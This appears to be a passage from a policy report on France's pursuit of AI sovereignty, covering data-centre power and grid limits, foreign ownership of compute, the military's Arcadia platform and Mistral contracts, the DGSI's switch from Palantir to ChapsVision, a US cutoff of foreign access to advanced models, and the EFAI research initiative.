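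The newly planned data centres could use most of France's surplus electricity. The AI Commission calculated that its 30,000 chips would use 110 gigawatt-hours a year at 60 per cent utilisation, or 0.22 per cent of France's electricity exports in 2023, which implies exports of about 50 terawatt-hours. At the same utilisation, SoftBank's 5 GW and the 3 GW at Fouju would together use about 42 terawatt-hours, more than four-fifths of the 2023 surplus. France has exported more since then, and the sites may never reach full size. But investors are competing for limited spare power, and households and factories will want some of it as they switch from oil and gas. In 2022 Macron promised up to 14 new reactors, but none will be running by 2031.

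For now, the grid is a tighter limit than the reactors. Loupia (2026) reports in *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu’à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center* that operators in the most congested parts of the Paris region wait up to nine years for a connection, longer than it takes to get the permits and build the data centre. Some projects in the queue may never go ahead but can still hold up others. Fouju is in the same region, though not necessarily in one of its congested areas. Given these delays, SoftBank's choice of the north looks sensible.

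### Who would control the capacity

Foreign companies have a large role in all these projects. SoftBank would own and operate its sites, Microsoft would own the one in Alsace, and Data4 has had a Canadian owner. Fouju has more mixed backing, with French public money and a French AI company alongside the Emirati fund. Bloomberg reports that the chips and cloud services will probably be American at every site, and at Fouju the chip supplier is also an investor.

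Less is public about who will rent the machines. Fouju's website describes the tenants only as companies that specialise in new technologies and develop AI. Mistral is an obvious candidate because it invested in the site. OpenAI is a plausible tenant in the north because SoftBank is both an investor in it and a customer, but that is a guess.

The government argues that computing capacity in France is better than capacity elsewhere. Clara Chappaz, the country's AI envoy, told Bloomberg that the strategy rests on France's existing mathematicians, carbon-free electricity and start-ups. The commission had argued more fully that France need not generate all the electricity it uses but would be in danger if it had to import 80 per cent of it, and that the same holds for computing power. A government can also find, count and shut down data centres on its own territory, and French courts and inspectors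 have powers over a building in Dunkirk that they lack over one in Texas. Judging by its budgets, the French state was never going to pay for several gigawatts of capacity by itself.

Critics answer that France merely hosts foreign-funded data centres. It provides land, permits and electricity, while the owner decides who gets the computing time and an American supplier decides who gets the chips. Stanciuc's headline describes Macron's AI pitch as "built on other people's billions". Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the left-wing leader, wants to "decolonise" technology from American influence. Local opponents add that the sites use a lot of water, raise housing costs and create few jobs.

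The critics have the stronger argument about sovereignty, if the word means control. French authorities could shut a site down, but they could not keep it supplied with new chips or make an American company serve French customers against orders from Washington. The government is right that the sites could bring investment and tax revenue, and that a French company might find it easier to rent compute nearby. But France could have these economic benefits without becoming more independent.

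Long contracts giving French companies and public bodies the right to use part of the capacity would narrow the gap, because a foreign owner could not simply rent that part to a higher bidder. The commission's joint purchasing scheme and tax credit were a step in that direction because they strengthened French demand, but the SoftBank and Fouju announcements mention no reserved share. The state could also be a large customer. The Next Web suggests that a domestic AI sector could build a business on a buyer of that size, and the assistant for civil servants is the first big test. Lecornu promised that it would be sovereign, but the government had not said who would build it.

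## Military AI, Palantir and the limits of independence from the United States

The armed forces are another customer large enough to support French AI companies, and for secret work they can insist on French suppliers. Since 2024 the defence ministry has set up its own AI agency, ordered a classified supercomputer and signed an agreement with Mistral. It is also developing Arcadia, a command platform meant as an alternative to software from the American company Palantir. Kayali's only traceable article on military AI is about Arcadia and follows her earlier work on surveillance cameras.

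### What the ministry has built

Sébastien Lecornu, then armed forces minister, presented a strategy for defence AI in March 2024 and created AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, soon afterwards. Its budget is about €300 million a year, not far below the yearly average for the whole second phase of the national AI strategy.

AMIAD's head, Bertrand Rondepierre, explained its purpose in *Bertrand Rondepierre*, an interview published by the French Ministry of the Armed Forces. The ministry had been poor at turning AI research into working military systems, and it relied on manufacturers for the expertise. AMIAD was to employ 300 people by 2026, three-quarters of them in technical jobs. Some of its work helps commanders decide faster, such as by analysing images from drones. The rest goes into weapons. In Ukraine, jamming cuts drones off from their pilots, so a drone needs enough autonomy to reach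 its target alone.

Much of the data for this work is secret, and in 2024 the ministry had no sufficiently powerful computer cleared to handle it. It planned to have a supercomputer at Mont-Valérien, a fort just west of Paris, by the end of 2025. Inside Telecom's *France Builds Decentralized AI Mesh to Survive US CLOUD ACT Chokehold* calls the machine ASGARD and reports that the ministry has activated it. The ministry gave the contract to the French telecoms company Orange and the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise, passing over France's supercomputer maker, Atos. The machine's AI chips are almost certainly American too, because no European company sells comparable ones.

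The models are easier to buy at home. In December 2025 the ministry awarded Mistral a three-year framework agreement, which AMIAD manages. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* lists models, assistants and document search tools. The armed services can use them, and so can public bodies such as the atomic energy commission (CEA) and the aerospace research centre (ONERA). The ministry can run the software on its own premises or in a private cloud. This matters more for control than Mistral's nationality, because nobody abroad can switch off a model that runs on the ministry's own machines.

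### Arcadia and the German notes

Satellites, radars, drones and soldiers send back far more data than any commander can read. Command software merges the data into a single picture of the battlefield. NATO bought Palantir's Maven Smart System in 2025 to do this, and also uses it for targeting and planning.

France developed Arcadia, its alternative to Maven, with Mistral, Safran, Thales and Airbus, according to *NATO drills* (Rommen, 2026). Arcadia is less centralised than Maven. It connects command posts and field servers in a mesh, so that units can keep working if the enemy destroys part of the network. The French army tested it in Romania and France before taking it to a NATO exercise in Poland in June 2026. General Patrick Justel, the army's deputy chief of staff, asked whether France should adopt Maven "blindly". He said European partners had told him they chose Maven because they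 had no alternative and would switch if Europe built one.

Germany seemed to agree. On 17 July Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed a declaration promising to examine a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence. The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* (2026) reports that the declaration named Arcadia as a starting point, alongside unspecified "comparable German solutions".

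Seven weeks later, on 3 September, Kayali and her POLITICO colleague Chris Lunday reported on internal German government notes that were much less enthusiastic. Stanciuc (2026) summarises their article in *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem*. German officials feared replacing dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one. In one note, they warned that working with Arcadia "must not undermine national efforts" to build a German platform. They also accepted that Germany would have to share information with the French system, so any later German platform would need to work with it.

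In light of Kayali and Lunday's report, the phrase "comparable German solutions" in the July declaration was probably meant to protect a separate German programme. Germany worries about depending on France, and France makes the same argument against Maven. France is surely less likely than the United States to cut Germany off, because the French and German economies and defence depend so closely on each other. Still, the German military would not control Arcadia if it needed France to modify or repair it.

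The EU had similar doubts, and had already refused to fund Arcadia as a project of common interest by the time Stanciuc wrote on 7 September. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reported in October that the project was refused because it was too French for the time being, even though the shortlisted bidders included about ten manufacturers from several countries.

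The refusal is a problem because the Arcadia programme costs billions of euros, according to La Lettre's *Thales* (2026), and AMIAD's budget could not cover that for long. Thales is campaigning loudly for the contracts, but the armed forces want competition, and Denmark's Systematic and France's ChapsVision are also competing. The version tested in Poland was therefore probably closer to a prototype than to the finished product. The ministry showed Arcadia to the press on 29 September and does not expect to put it into service before the end of 2027, according to Lausson's *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (2026).

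### Palantir and the DGSI

The DGSI, France's domestic intelligence service, has used Palantir's data-analysis software since 2016 and renewed the contract for three years in December 2025. On 16 June 2026 Lecornu, by then prime minister, announced in a video that the DGSI had chosen ChapsVision to replace "the American giant Palantir". Palantir replied that its contract "remains fully in force", Landauro reported for Reuters in *French domestic spy agency ditches Palantir for local rival, PM says*.

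Both statements were true, because Lecornu had announced a successor but had not cancelled the contract. His office then said that the DGSI would keep Palantir's tools until it could integrate ChapsVision's, which would probably take several years. It told AFP that this would avoid a "capacity gap" in a field essential to national security, according to Zeta's *French spies drop AI giant Palantir over US overreliance fears*. The three-year contract, renewed in December 2025, should run until about the end of 2028, so most of the changeover could happen while Palantir is still under contract. Semafor's *France's spy agency drops Palantir* wrongly reported that the agency had ended the contract.

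The renewal makes sense as a precaution, though it looks odd next to an announcement six months later. The DGSI could not leave its analysts without a working system while it installed an untried one.

Lecornu justified the switch by pointing to Washington's decision, four days earlier, to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. He said France could not depend on partners capable of doing that. Großwald's *France's DGSI Drops Palantir for ChapsVision After a US AI-Access Restriction* (2026) concludes from this that the restriction caused the decision. The dates make this unlikely. ChapsVision's selection, under a state project called OTDH, had been expected for months, according to Baba Aissa's *Validée sur le papier, pas encore sur le terrain* (2026). Germany's domestic intelligence service had also picked ChapsVision some weeks before. The American order may have affected when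 and how Lecornu announced the choice, but it can hardly have caused it.

ChapsVision, founded in 2019, had revenue of €200 million in 2025, about a twentieth of Palantir's $4.5 billion. It was one of the three winners of the Olympic camera tender, but nobody used its software at the Games, and working for the DGSI will be a much harder test.

The company has grown quickly since June. By late July it had won contracts across French ministries, and its chief executive, Silvano Sansoni, was talking of becoming "a European champion", according to The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026). At the end of August, Journal du Net's *ChapsVision* (2026) reported that its platform, ArgonOS, would equip much of the French administration. These contracts show that the state wants ChapsVision to succeed, but they are little evidence that its software can do what Palantir's does.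 There has been no public sign that the DGSI has finished the switch.

Other European customers are also moving away from Palantir. The Dutch government wants a full alternative within two years, Denmark is reportedly looking for local replacements, and the German armed forces have excluded the company from their defence cloud. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, compared the German debate to "conversations about witchcraft" and argued that his software had proved itself on every serious battlefield. Oren (2026) reports in *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* that by 1 December he was accusing European officials of recklessness. Karp has an obvious interest in the matter, but few of his opponents dispute that the software works, and they object instead to who controls it.

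### The American restriction and the Evian summit

Lecornu was referring to the US order that banned foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for eighteen days from 12 June 2026. The US government imposed the ban on national-security grounds and made no exception for allies. Kurrant's *After The Fable 5 Cutoff, DGSI Drops Palantir For France’s ChapsVision* describes it as an export-control order, which would explain why it was based on nationality. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States.

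Macron was hosting the G7 in Evian while the order was in force. On 17 June he led talks between the heads of government and technology executives about offering the most advanced models through "trusted partners", presumably companies or governments that Washington was willing to vouch for. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, and had already discussed options with Amodei. A diplomat told Bloomberg that Macron planned to push for European access.

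On Tuesday the prime minister said France could not rely on its partners' goodwill, and on Wednesday President Macron appealed for it. These positions are less contradictory than they sound, because French companies and researchers needed the models that week and no French programme could have replaced them in that time. But Macron was negotiating with people who could not grant what he wanted. Amodei had switched the models off because his government told him to, and only that government could let him switch them back on.

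It is unclear whether the talks helped end the restriction. No lasting trusted-partner agreement from Evian is publicly known, so France appears to have regained access without a guarantee of keeping it.

### EFAI and the Paris call

Macron turned to a longer-term European answer on 2 December 2026, when Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) at the Tech Creators Summit in Paris. EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory for open research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026).

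EFAI will start with more than €1 billion. That probably includes the €800 million that private founders have committed over five years, or €160 million a year. The member states also plan to provide 100 million GPU hours (one AI chip working for one hour) a year for five years, enough to run about 11,400 chips continuously. In 2024 the AI Commission wanted 30,000 for France alone. EFAI could therefore do serious research on new methods, but it could not train models on the scale of the American leaders.

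The two founding companies named by the Élysée are Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl, and the American chip designer AMD. A laboratory meant to strengthen European sovereignty will therefore begin with American money, and probably with American chips. This is a sensible way to get the laboratory running, but it leaves Europe's deepest dependence on the United States unchanged.

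The Élysée published a second text that evening, the *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026). It covers industrial projects, the conditions for their success and a joint call for action. The projects are most likely those that Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, presented at the close of the summit on behalf of eight companies: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens.

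Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, plan to develop European computing capacity. Airbus, ASML, BMW and Siemens plan to create centres to design chips for cars, aircraft and robots. BMW, Mistral and Siemens plan to build models for designing and testing vehicles.

The French presidency estimates that these projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035, but nobody has pledged that money. A separate group of 80 companies presented about 30 projects together worth more than €3 billion. The Commission is also preparing an equity fund for technological sovereignty. The chip-design centres come closest to addressing the real weakness, but designing a chip is only the first step in producing it, and chips for cars and robots are not the kind used to train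 large models.

### The choices before the 2027 election

Lecornu comes closest to advocating full independence. "We cannot accept new strategic dependencies in the digital sphere," he said in June, according to NDTV's *France Drops US Spy Software Palantir, Bets On Homegrown AI*. Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026) reports that the chief of the defence staff has also argued that France cannot leave the mastery of data to either China or the United States. The best argument for this position is that nobody can predict which dependence a foreign government will use. Few people in Paris would have guessed in May that Washington would cut off its allies' access to a commercial AI model.

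The main objection is that Europe does not yet have products to replace American ones. Admiral Pierre Vandier, a senior NATO commander, sees "no real competitor" to Palantir that could deliver quickly enough, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*. NATO wanted a system urgently and bought Palantir's Maven in about six months. Vandier was defending his own alliance's purchase, but he is a French officer with no obvious reason to favour an American supplier. Lecornu's office conceded much of his point when it kept Palantir at the DGSI.

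Rondepierre argues for selective sovereignty. He considers it "not realistic to want to produce everything ourselves" and thinks France should instead master existing technologies well enough that its own people could do the work if it lost access to some of them. One way to decide what to master first is to ask how soon losing each technology would cause harm. The effects in the table are estimates, and the one for Palantir assumes that its software runs on the DGSI's own servers.

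| What France uses | American supplier | Likely effect of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| The most advanced commercial models | Anthropic, OpenAI | Access ends within hours |
| Data analysis at the DGSI | Palantir | Updates and support stop; the system slowly degrades |
| The classified supercomputer | Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the chip designer | It keeps running, but repairs and expansion become difficult |
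| Mistral's models on the ministry's machines | The chip designer | The models keep running, but better ones become harder to train |

On this reasoning, France was right to start with software and models it can run itself. Chips are the greater weakness in the long run, but installed chips keep working after an embargo, so France would have some time to react. The main objection to Rondepierre's approach is that this time may be short, because AI hardware ages quickly and an army that cannot replace its chips would fall behind within a few years.

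Colonel Bruno de San Nicola, a French officer at NATO, wrote in December 2025 that Maven and Artemis, another French military data system, were "complementary". He saw Maven as the proven tool and Artemis as the autonomy Europe will need later, as quoted in The Wald Brief's *Can Europe Escape Palantir?*. The danger is that the temporary tool becomes permanent, because once staff have trained on Maven and built their procedures around it, Arcadia will have to be considerably better to displace it.

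Macron's proposal at Evian is a policy of negotiated access. It costs little and, unlike the other two policies, gives French users the best models immediately. The main objection, which Lecornu himself raised, is that access lasts only as long as the goodwill behind it. Europe has leverage because the makers of the most advanced chips need ASML's machines, but using it would mean threatening an ally, which would also hurt European companies.

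The strongest case is for selective sovereignty, with independence in defence and negotiated access for civilian work that can survive an interruption. Losing a model for eighteen days is a nuisance for most companies, but it could be a disaster for an intelligence service trying to stop a terrorist plot. France already follows something like this policy, although its ministers often talk as if they were pursuing full independence.

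Macron cannot stand again in the presidential election of spring 2027. AFP reports that candidates from across the political spectrum had made calls of their own before the DGSI announcement, so a return to Palantir would be politically awkward for the winner. The next president will still have to make the costly decisions. Arcadia will not enter service before the end of 2027, the DGSI's Palantir contract should expire about a year after that, and EFAI will need money and computing time into the early 2030s.
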